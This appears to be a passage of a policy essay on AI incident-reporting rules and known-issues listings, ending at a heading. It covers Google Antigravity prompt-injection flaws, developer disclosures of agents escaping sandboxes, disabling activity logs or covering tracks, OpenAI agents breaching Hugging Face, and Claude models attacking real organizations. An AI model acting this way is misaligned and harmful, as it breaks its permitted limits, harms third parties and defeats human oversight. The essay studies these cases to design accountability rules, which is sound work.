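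CVE totals are also a poor measure of safety. Linux had 2.7 times as many CVEs as Microsoft partly because it counts flaws that other projects might fix without comment. An official who ranked AI developers' safety by the length of their disclosures would make the same mistake and penalize the most candid developers.

### Duties triggered by attacks

Some security rules depend on whether attackers are using a flaw, regardless of when it became public. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are using, which helps organizations decide what to fix first. Old flaws can be added to the catalog. stack.watch's *Linux Kernel*, which seems to reproduce the catalog's dates, gives the date March 3, 2022 for a flaw with a 2016 CVE number.

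The EU now has such a reporting duty. Article 14 of its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products, requires manufacturers to report "any actively exploited vulnerability" they become aware of in their products. The text, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), contains no exception for flaws that are already public. So if attackers start using a flaw that a company listed a year ago, the company must report it.

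The duty began on September 11, 2026, more than a year before the act's main technical rules, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The company reports to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, at the same time. ENISA (2026) sets out the steps:

- An early warning is due within 24 hours of becoming aware that attackers are using the flaw.
- General information and an initial assessment are due within 72 hours.
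- A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

Earlier disclosure matters in one respect, because Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* requires the 72-hour notification "unless the relevant information has already been provided". The exception saves the company from sending officials the same facts twice, but a general warning to customers would not meet it. The duty also applies to each flaw, not each attack. On a natural reading, a company whose product suffers 10,000 attacks through one flaw files one set of reports, which would avoid much of the flood of reports that worries supporters of a disclosure-relative threshold.

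A company does not have to search its old products for flaws, and the reporting duty is not retroactive. But Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) points out that a customer complaint or a news story can start the time limit for reporting. The duty also continues after the company stops supporting a product.

| Scheme | What triggers it | Effect of earlier publication |
|---|---|---|
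| Bug bounty | A flaw that is new to the company | Usually no payment |
| US catalog of exploited flaws | Evidence of attacks | None |
| EU Article 14 | The manufacturer learns of attacks | None, though it need not repeat facts it has already given officials |

Like the severity triggers in the bills before Congress, Article 14 prevents a company from avoiding reports by keeping a long list of known issues. But it applies late. Springlex's text defines an actively exploited flaw as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, so even an alarming demonstration by a researcher doesn't count. Flaws that affect only a company's internal systems are also mostly exempt, according to the security firm Compass Security. A similar rule for AI would miss much of what matters, because an agent can disable its activity log without any attacker, and may do so inside the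 developer's own research systems.

### The known-issues page for Google's Antigravity

On November 18, 2025, Google released Antigravity, a coding tool with an AI agent that can read files, run commands and browse the web. A dispute soon arose about what a listing in its known issues covers.

The list had two entries, both about *prompt injection*, in which an AI system follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. The first was that the agent could leak a user's data. The second was that it could run an attacker's commands, but this entry covered only the settings that let the agent run commands without asking. Researchers were invited to report cases that occurred with automatic commands switched off.

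The day after the release, the security company Mindgard reported a flaw that let a malicious project install code that ran whenever the user opened Antigravity. The flaw worked even with automatic commands switched off. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) says Google closed the report within two days, replying that "we already know about this issue" and marking it as intended behavior. In the list's second entry, Google had invited reports of code that ran with automatic commands off, so the list seems to have been a poor basis for the refusal.

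Google reopened the report after Mindgard objected. On November 25, Mindgard noticed that Google had expanded the entry on data leaks from one specific route to "multiple vectors" and leaks "by other means". Mindgard published its findings that day. Hours later, Google told Mindgard that it had asked the product team to decide whether a fix was needed, and that the flaw initially seemed too minor for a reward.

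Mindgard suspected Google of quietly rewriting the list in response to reports, but other researchers had reported further ways to leak data that same week, and Google may simply have added them. Mindgard also says that the new wording did not cover its flaw either. Even so, "by other means" covers every way to leak data that nobody has found yet. A researcher who finds one can no longer count on a reward, even though the company learns something new from the report.

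Some of the flaws were much older than the list. Antigravity is based on Windsurf, a coding tool whose code Google had licensed. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* (2025) describes flaws that its author had reported in Windsurf in May 2025, several of which also worked in Antigravity. Google began listing them only after researchers reported them again. Simon Willison's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (2025) notes that the listed issues were ineligible for rewards, but also that Google said it was working on fixes.

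These exclusions don't seem to have stopped people from looking. Several researchers examined Antigravity in its first week, and some published findings they could not expect to be paid for. The publicity also brings customers to security companies and builds independent researchers' reputations. The earlier calculation therefore overstates how much a refused bounty discourages searching, at least for a famous new product. It may be more accurate for an obscure one.

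The evidence on fixing is more worrying. In June 2026, Odson and Morris showed in *Faking the Pipeline* that attackers could still make Antigravity leak data through a type of flaw on Google's known-issues list, almost seven months after Google expanded the entry for it. They add that AI companies have begun to treat this type of flaw as expected behavior.

It's unclear whether the listing caused the delay. Odson and Morris think there is no single line of code to fix, because language models do not reliably distinguish the material they read from the instructions they should follow. Embrace The Red describes the necessary repairs as relatively simple, such as asking the user before the agent takes certain actions. If the problem is hard, Google would probably have been slow even without a list, but if the repairs are simple, the listing may have made them easier to put off.

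Google did fix a flaw outside the listed categories. Pillar Security, another security company, found a way to run an attacker's code in Antigravity's strictest mode. According to CyberScoop, it reported the flaw on January 6, 2026, and Google fixed it on February 28 and paid a bounty. One case is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that researchers still have a reason to look for unlisted flaws when a list has clear limits.

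### What AI bounties leave out

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude issues the company already knows about, as did the criteria Google (2023) published for its AI products. Those criteria also excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer available online. The American state laws similarly exclude information that people can find elsewhere.

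Google's AI bounty program has a broader exclusion, covering whole kinds of AI behavior. According to SecurityWeek, it does not pay for reports of prompt injections, jailbreaks (ways to talk a model out of its restrictions) or alignment issues. Google encourages researchers to report these problems but thinks a bounty is the wrong format for them, because the program is mainly meant to reward reports of security flaws and abuse. The exclusion is not entirely clear, since the flaw that earned Pillar Security a bounty also involved prompt injection.

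An outsider who discovered that an agent switches off its activity log would probably have found an alignment issue, so they would earn nothing under these terms, even if nobody at the company had known about it. There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because anyone can produce a slightly different jailbreak in minutes, and paying for each would attract thousands of nearly identical reports. But that justifies paying only for new types of behavior, or for evidence of how often a behavior occurs, rather than excluding the whole category.

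### Records kept by outsiders

Outsiders can also record a flaw that a company has refused to recognize. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, gave Mindgard's finding its own identifier, with links to Mindgard's account and Google's report number. Customers and researchers can track the flaw whether Google calls it new, known or intended.

Such records depend on someone publishing the flaw first, and their quality varies. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. OECD's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026) describes a flaw that researchers found and Google fixed. Its explanation also says that someone "exploited" the flaw and treats this as direct harm, though the summary mentions no attack on a real user. Article 14 would require a report within 24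 hours for a real attack, but no report for a demonstration by researchers.

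## What AI developers have disclosed so far

Most of what outsiders know about AI agents breaking out of tests comes from the developers, in documents that no law clearly required. These documents show what each company disclosed, how precisely, and how soon, but they show much less about its motives. A company that discloses a behavior late may have hidden it, failed to look for it, or not understood what its staff had seen.

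### One behavior in several system cards

Developers test agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be closed off from everything else. Anthropic has published figures on how often its models reach outside one, which Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of test scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, released in June.

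This disclosure shows what the model did, under which conditions, how often, and how that compares with earlier models. If a later model did the same in 10% of scenarios, Anthropic could hardly argue that the disclosure had already covered it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes severe incidents individually, all involving early versions of the model. In one, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and send a message to a researcher, and the model leaked information in the process. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026) gives the rate of escapes in which the model covered its tracks as under 0.001%.

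Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes real behavior similar to that of the hypothetical agent that switches off its activity log. Cases involving disabled checks occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Anthropic attributes them to the model trying to finish the user's task.

| Anthropic's card | Rate of sandbox breaches | Conditions | Severity | Comparison with earlier models | Where it appears |
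|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 (245 pages) | Under 0.001%, for escapes with covered tracks | Early versions of the model | Severe, for the worst incidents | Less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6 | Alignment section |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (over 200 pages) | No rate, because it was a single incident | An outside partner's test | Low | None alongside the incident | Executive summary |
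| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | 3.1% | Deliberately weakened sandbox | Low, for misalignment risk overall | 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 | Section 6.5.1 |

OpenAI and Google have disclosed related behavior in forms that are hard to compare with these rates. OpenAI's system card for o1, a 2024 model, details one case in which the target of a hacking exercise failed to start and the model used a misconfigured part of the test setup to get the answer anyway. OpenAI called the behavior benign, but a rate can't be calculated from one case. Its August 2026 account of the Hugging Face breach has charts showing that agents probed the limits of their environment more often as a training run went on, but these charts compare stages of training rather than released models.

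Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 covers tests of the model's stealth and its understanding of its own situation. These tests measure whether a model *could* evade oversight, whereas Anthropic's sandbox figures measure how often a model oversteps when it has the chance. A company could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so readers cannot tell from these documents which developer's agents behave best.

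### What a rate leaves out

Even for one model, the rate depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5 reached outside the weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Anthropic also reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs on several models and found serious incidents in six, or 0.004%.

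These figures count different actions under different conditions, so they do not contradict each other. But a developer that wanted to look safe could publish only the last kind, and one that wanted to show improvement could publish the first.

Another problem is that a model may behave better when it detects a test. Anthropic reported signs that awareness of being tested had shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its behavioral audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues that the wording of the Mythos 5.2 card leaves the prevalence of this awareness unclear, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how it changes what the model does.

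The missing estimate matters a lot. Suppose a model recognizes a share *a* of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those. If its measured rate of bad behavior is *r*, its rate in the remaining scenarios is

r / (1 − a).

With r at 3.1% and a at 43%, the result is 5.4%, still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. If the model recognized 95% of the scenarios, the result would be 62%. It is extreme to assume that the model behaves perfectly in every test it recognizes, and the 43% comes from different tests. Even so, a precise figure can leave readers unsure how the model will behave in ordinary use.

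### Whether long documents bury bad news

The Mythos 5.2 card is more than 200 pages long, so readers could miss a good deal in it. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major release, published his assessment two days after the model came out. Sandbox escapes are the 22nd of 37 headings in that review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He writes that he concentrates on what is new, and he found no meaningful differences from earlier cards in the section on how Anthropic trained the model.

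Pogorelec and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, both put the sandbox result in their headlines the day after the release, so in practice it was not buried. But the result was good news that Anthropic had good reason to promote, so it is a weak test of whether the company buries results.

The Mythos 5.1 card reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity but still included it in the card's executive summary. It also raised its assessment of the model's alignment risk from very low to low.

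Anthropic also records later changes to its system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated June 9, opens with a list of corrections made on June 11, including one to an error in the description of a result. By Mindgard's account, Google kept no visible record of the change when it expanded the Antigravity known-issues list.

The length of these documents is a bigger problem for people who don't follow the field. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mowshowitz's review of the September release on Don't Worry About the Vase, recommends also knowing the previous cards and the August risk report. The misalignment section alone of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more than 60 pages long. One of the two models it mainly concerns appears only as "Model 2". Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason, so readers can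 at least see where information is missing.

### AI risks in company filings

Public companies have also begun to list AI among their risk factors. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Most of the companies that added these warnings use AI rather than develop it, and many were worried about their reputations.

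In its annual report for 2018, Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned that products using AI "can raise new or exacerbate existing ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges". The warning would apply to any company that sells AI products, and it contains none of the names, dates and figures that Hope and colleagues counted as signs of specific disclosure. By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.5 technical report names the model, describes the tests and gives scores.

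The difference is weak evidence of concealment, because a filing is meant to warn investors of what might hurt the company, while a technical report describes how one model performed. But the difference does show that the same company can describe AI risk precisely for one audience and vaguely for another. If an agency accepted either document as a prior disclosure, the company's lawyers would point to the vaguer one, since it covers more.

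### Who disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and when

The public learned in stages, over almost six weeks, how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

| Date | Who disclosed | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI | In a separate incident, a pre-release model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code |
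| July 21 | OpenAI | Its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach |
| July 28 | Hugging Face and OpenAI | A 23-page report from Hugging Face and a seven-point update from OpenAI |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI's full technical report and an independent report on the models' behavior |

An investigation prompted by a security alert on July 19 connected the agents to the breach the next day, and OpenAI (2026) published its first account on July 21. California's reporting law would have allowed 15 days if it had applied.

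Arnold and Llerena go through the parts of the law's deception trigger to show why it is doubtful that the law applied. The agents may have deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish the task. The evaluation exemption probably would not have excused OpenAI, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. The hardest requirement to satisfy is a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the breach hurt nobody and caused limited financial damage.

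The first account left out much of what a regulator would want to know. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Among the facts that Arnold and Llerena listed as missing were:

- how secure the sandbox had been;
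- whether the task had put strong pressure on the agents to cheat;
- how the models' safeguards differed from those of public versions;
- how long OpenAI took to detect the breach;
- whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before.

On July 28, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that, in the same incident, agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) noted the next day that the company still faced pressure to publish more.

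OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarizes the August report, answers most of the remaining questions, and some of the answers are embarrassing. In late May, an internal team had seen agents passing messages to one another and reaching the internet without permission. The staff who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this behavior was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI sent its alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident. The agents had mostly been working on tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards in the company's products would have flagged the breach as unsafe.

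OpenAI says the people who saw the behavior in late May and the people who managed the security response each had different information. Outsiders cannot fully check that explanation. But OpenAI itself disclosed the late-May observation, and a company trying to hide it would have had good reason to leave it out.

The July 20 disclosure that an OpenAI model had escaped a sandbox shows how a disclosure-relative threshold could fail. Under a loose version of the rule, OpenAI could have argued the next day that the Hugging Face breach was another sandbox escape and therefore a listed behavior. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treats the two as separate incidents, and the second was clearly worse for outsiders.

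### Incidents that nobody had noticed

The breach led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. It began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all such tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, the earliest dating from April. It notified the organizations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The two organizations it had been able to reach had not noticed the access.

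Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. The company therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It also acknowledges that in all four runs of one incident, the model kept attacking after identifying the target as real in its reasoning.

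In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

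The January incident took about eight months to reach the public. Anthropic seems not to have known about it for most of that time, because it had failed to look for such incidents, not because it withheld a report. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have shortened the delay.

A system card can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, the day staff finished identifying the three incidents. Its summary compares the new model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as having very low alignment risk. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the incidents. The timing is awkward, but it does not suggest that Anthropic was hiding the incidents, since it published them six days later.

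These cases are some evidence against the fear that developers keep quiet about what they find, since Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims had not detected. But the evidence is subject to selection bias, because incidents that companies successfully conceal never enter the record. The sequence also suggests that one company's public disclosure can lead another to look for similar faults. A confidential report from OpenAI to a state agency would probably not have prompted Anthropic to do so, at least not within two days.

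### Late results and limits on outsiders

Developers publish some results only after people have started using a model. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. That first card was short, and critics said it left out important safety results. Google described the early release as experimental, which may explain the delay.

Anthropic's analysis of the UK test also took time, appearing on October 23, 80 days after AISI published its own report on August 4. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model had created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, behavior that Anthropic called severe. The public learned the basic facts earlier because AISI was free to publish them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*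 (2026) also acknowledged the incident at the end of August.

Outside evaluators who depend on a developer for access have less freedom. Anthropic planned to give METR all the transcripts of its July incidents but only limited use of the models. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers of its risk reports from revealing confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including criticism of its redactions. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

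A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned contact with outside evaluators. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job.

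In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public evidence does not show which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators, which would reduce what outsiders learn.

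### Whether reporting duties caused any of this

Nobody has shown that a reporting duty led a developer to skip a test, delay a result or restrict an evaluator. The concern is reasonable in theory, but the known cases have other explanations, including misunderstandings with a partner, poor communication between teams and commercial haste. The state laws are also too new and too narrow to explain much of what happened. Google published its model card late, but did so before California's law existed, and the breaches arguably didn't meet that law's criteria for reporting.

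Developers also said little about their models' own misconduct before the laws took effect. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had published two reports that year on people misusing its models, and OpenAI had published eight since February 2024. Reports on misuse show a developer catching wrongdoers, so they are less embarrassing than reports on what its models did unprompted. But there may also have been fewer serious agent incidents to report then.

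To find out whether reporting duties discourage testing, a researcher would need records of how much developers searched for problems, including tests they planned and then dropped. The state laws' evaluation exemption offers a possible comparison because it covers purpose-built tests but not the reading of ordinary logs. If the duty discourages searching, log reading should grow more slowly than purpose-built testing once the duty applies.

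Suppose that in 2025 a developer spent 1,000 staff hours a month on purpose-built tests and 1,000 on reading logs, and that in 2027 it spends 1,300 and 1,100. Log reading has grown by 200 hours less than testing, which would be consistent with the reporting duty discouraging it. The comparison would need several companies, and it could still mislead. The Hugging Face breach gave every developer a strong reason to read more logs, which could hide a real deterrent effect. Internal messages explaining why staff dropped a test would be more direct evidence, though a company would rarely publish them.

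## Reporting rules that resist notice-dumping

A rule can exempt disclosed behavior without rewarding vague disclosure if it sets strict conditions for the exemption and still requires exempted events to be counted. European law on medical devices already works roughly like this. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to report every serious incident except expected side effects. To qualify for this exemption, a side effect must be clearly documented in the product information and quantified in the technical file, so a warning alone is not enough. Manufacturers must also monitor exempted side effects and report any increase.

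The draft rule below applies the same idea to the agent that sometimes switches off its activity log. No AI law contains this rule. It would require a developer to report any serious behavior of its model to an agency within 15 days of discovering it, unless a valid listing covers that behavior. The italicized clauses limit what a listing can do. Listing is optional, so a developer that finds the conditions too expensive can report the events instead.

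### What a listing has to contain

*A listing covers a behavior only if it names the behavior, the conditions that produce it, its rate and its severity.*

"May take unexpected actions" meets none of the requirements. A valid entry might read: "When the agent has permission to change system settings and runs low on disk space, it switches off its activity log in 2 of every 10,000 sessions. It has always reported this in its summary." This entry would not cover an agent that hid the gap in the log, which is more severe, or one that switched off the log when it had plenty of disk space.

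The American rule for drugs in trials, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, tests severity and specificity the same way as the rule for drugs on the market. It also treats a reaction as unexpected if the company's brochure mentions it only as occurring with that class of drugs. By analogy, a statement that large language models sometimes evade monitoring would not count as listing the behavior for any particular model.

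The conditions are the hardest part to write. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, trace incidents to three kinds of cause: how the developer built the system, the context in which the agent worked, and errors in the agent's own understanding or decisions. A listing could cover the system and the context by naming the model version, its standing instructions, its tools and permissions, and the type of task. In one case they cite, an agent with remote access to a user's computer changed so much on it that the computer stopped working. An entry that left out the remote access would not have helped a customer avoid this.

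The main cost is measurement, estimated earlier at $30,000 a year per entry. A developer could still cheat by stating conditions that cover almost everything, such as "during long tasks", or by filing hundreds of narrow entries about things that have never happened. The next clause deals with the narrow entries.

*A listing must rest on at least two observed events, and it must appear in a separate annex to the system card.*

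European drug trials have a similar arrangement. *How to Interpret an Investigator's Brochure for Meaningful Risk Assessment* (Rengelshausen, Breithaupt-Groegler and colleagues, 2021) explains that the company's brochure lists expected reactions and their frequencies in a table, in a separate section. The company should state there that the list is not a full account of the drug's safety. A separate list is useful for AI developers too, because they should also warn customers about hazards that nobody has seen yet. They can put any number of such warnings in the rest of the card without exempting themselves from reporting.

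The British guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*, in force since April 28, 2026, also covers doubtful cases. If nobody can tell whether the drug caused a serious event, the company must assume it did when deciding whether to report, but generally can't use that event to justify a listing. Similarly, a gap in the log that might have been an ordinary software crash could be reportable, but it would not count toward the two events.

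This clause makes a developer report the first events individually even if it expected the problem. The developer might try to get the behavior listed sooner by provoking it in a test, but that does little harm as long as the listed rate comes from ordinary use. A contrived test might produce the behavior in 30% of runs, and if the developer could list that rate instead, the real rate could rise more than a thousandfold without exceeding it.

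### Behavior that no listing exempts

*The developer must report the following every time: a death or serious injury, unauthorized access to another organization's systems, theft or copying of the model's weights, substantial help with a weapon capable of mass casualties, and deception of the developer about what the model has done to its monitoring.*

Without this clause, a developer could have a serious event treated as routine by describing it well. The list can include an agent that disables its log and says so, but not one that hides the gap from its developer.

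For years, public health has used a list of diseases, including smallpox, that countries must report to the World Health Organization even if there is only a single case. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea for AI in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their framework for alerting other countries calls for immediate escalation when an AI helps someone with weapons of mass destruction, when model weights are stolen, or when a developer loses control of a model, even if no one has confirmed harm yet.

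In a test on ten documented incidents, the full framework escalated five, produced a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. One of the two alerts concerned a coding agent that, on its own, researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Lists of grave events can therefore miss early signs of trouble, so the draft also covers serious behavior that is merely new. The test is weak evidence for any particular list because it included only ten cases, and the people who designed the framework judged them.

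The clause will produce repetitive reports if the list grows too long. A developer might also classify a serious event as minor. The European Parliament and Council addressed this problem by requiring device makers to report whenever they are unsure whether an incident qualifies. Applying that rule to every behavior would encourage the defensive filing that Takáts described in banks, so the draft applies it only to this short list.

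### When a listing starts and ends

*A listing applies only to events that happen after it takes effect.*

Judging an event by the list in force when it occurred prevents a developer from finding a behavior, writing an entry and then treating its own discovery as already listed. The British guidance also uses the list from the date of the event, not the date the company heard about it. In the Antigravity dispute, Google expanded an entry in the week after a flaw was reported. Under this rule, the expanded entry could not have covered that flaw.

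The clause could penalize developers for reviewing old transcripts. A company that searches a year of them may find hundreds of events from before the listing, each of which would otherwise need its own report. The draft lets the developer put them all in one file.

*A listing expires after a year unless the developer renews it with counts from that year.*

Old warnings pile up in annual reports and on drug labels because keeping them takes almost no effort. Rengelshausen and colleagues note that drug companies update their trial lists annually where necessary, but the entries do not lapse automatically. Automatic expiry is a new proposal that would require a developer to measure a reported behavior again each year to keep its entry. A developer that no longer sees the behavior would let the entry expire.

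*A listing does not pass automatically to a new model.*

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 reached outside its weakened sandbox more than twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2. If the older model's rate had carried over as the reporting threshold for Mythos 5.2, the newer model could have done this more than twelve times as often as it did without exceeding the threshold.

Updates to an existing model can matter as much. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial. The draft therefore ends a listing when the developer changes the weights, or any instructions or tools that the entry names as conditions.

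That would be a heavy burden for a company that updates its model every week. At 2 events per 10,000 sessions, a developer needs about 100,000 sessions to collect 20 events. For minor updates, the listing can stay in force for 30 days while the developer collects new counts. Developers will be tempted to call every update minor, so somebody else has to decide which updates are minor.

### Who decides whether a listing is good enough

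*A listing takes effect only when a reviewer outside the developer accepts it, and the reviewer can later withdraw it.*

EU medical device law relies on review after the event. If a doctor or patient reports a suspected serious incident to the authority, the authority informs the manufacturer, which may reply that the incident is an expected side effect. If the authority disagrees, it can demand a full report. This works only if somebody outside the company notices the incident, and a customer may never find out that an AI agent switched off its log.

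British regulators must authorize the list for a drug trial before the company can use it. The draft follows that model, and silence never counts as acceptance. A developer that files 500 entries at once must keep reporting events while the reviewer works through them, so notice-dumping delays the exemptions the developer wants most.

In the earlier calculation, vague entries became worthwhile once reviewers mistook more than about 28% of them for specific ones. A reviewer could check an entry for vagueness by asking two people who do not know the developer's view which of ten sample events it covers. If they often disagree, the entry is too vague. This test is also a new proposal, and nobody knows yet how often carefully written entries would fail it.

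Prior review takes time and staff. A developer could also get around it by hiring a lenient reviewer. Even the independent auditors that Illinois will require may not want to reject the listings of a developer that pays their fees. The agency should either assign the reviewers or recheck a random sample of their decisions.

### Counting what the listing exempts

*The developer counts listed events by cause and by type of system, and sends the agency totals every quarter. The agency publishes them.*

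Publication prevents a repeat of what happened with surgical staplers, whose failures went into a database that surgeons could not see. The breakdown by system would show whether logs had started going missing on the computers that train new models instead of in customers' spreadsheets. Gomez and colleagues recommend looking for abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of a continuing harm, a principle they say no AI framework has yet adopted.

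EU device law allows manufacturers to report similar serious incidents in summaries if they have found the cause or taken corrective action, or if the incidents are common and well documented. The authority must first agree to the format, content and frequency of the summaries. The MDCG, a group representing national device regulators, tells manufacturers in its draft guidance, *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024), to look for trends in events worldwide. The AI draft does the same, since a model that misbehaves in one country is the same model that customers use in others.

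Counting events takes little work once the developer has a monitor. Developers can most easily evade the count by attributing several unrelated faults to one familiar cause, so the totals need a category for events with no established cause.

### A worked trigger for rising rates

*If listed events become significantly more common, the developer reports this within 15 days and the exemption stops until a reviewer accepts a new listing.*

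Suppose the card's annex discloses 2 events per 10,000 sessions, and the agent runs 100,000 sessions next month under the stated conditions. The expected number of events is

λ = 100,000 × 2/10,000 = 20.

If events occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!.

Adding up these chances from a given count upward shows how surprising that count would be if nothing had changed.

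| Events in the month | Chance of at least this many at the listed rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 15.7% |
| 30 | 2.2% |
| 31 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.8% |

The smallest count with a chance below 1% is 32, so 32 events trigger a report. A single listing would cause a false alarm about once in ten years. A developer with 50 such listings should expect about five false alarms a year.

If the true rate doubled, the trigger would detect it in the first month 91% of the time. If the rate rose by 50%, the trigger would detect it 38% of the time in the first month and 76% of the time within three months.

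The FDA tried something similar for drugs from 1985 to 1997 and dropped it, which is the best evidence against this clause. The FDA's rule compared each period with the one before, so a rate that grew by 50% every period would never have triggered a report, even after it had grown fivefold. The draft avoids this by comparing every month with the listed rate. Developers can also count sessions directly, which drug companies could not do with patients. But the FDA concluded that urgent reports work best for rare, unexpected reactions, and that may be true of AI too.

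EU device makers must report statistically significant increases, but they choose the statistical method and write it into a plan beforehand. A fixed 1% level would prevent an AI developer from choosing a lenient test. It is hard to tell how well the European duty works. The central database was not fully functional when MDCG drafted its guidance, so manufacturers were sending trend reports to national authorities instead.

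The trigger works badly for very rare and very common events. At 1 event per 100,000 sessions, the developer expects one event a month and the trigger is five. A doubling of the rate would set it off in only about 5% of months, so rare behavior needs a longer counting period. But with 10 million sessions, a rise of about 5% would set it off. The draft therefore also requires the observed rate to be at least 25% above the listed one. EU law has a less precise filter, under which an increase counts only if it could significantly affect the balance of risks and benefits.

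The listed rate may also be a poor estimate. Suppose it came from 2 events in only 10,000 sessions, and the next 100,000 sessions had 32. Even if the true rate had not changed, 2 or fewer of the 34 events would fall in the first 10,000 sessions about 39% of the time. To avoid arguments about this, the draft treats the listed rate as a ceiling that the developer has accepted. A cautious developer would collect more data first, or list a slightly higher rate and explain it to customers. The reviewer should reject a ceiling far above what the data support, because a developer that could list 20 events per 10,000 sessions could have a tenfold increase without exceeding the ceiling.

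#### Clustered events

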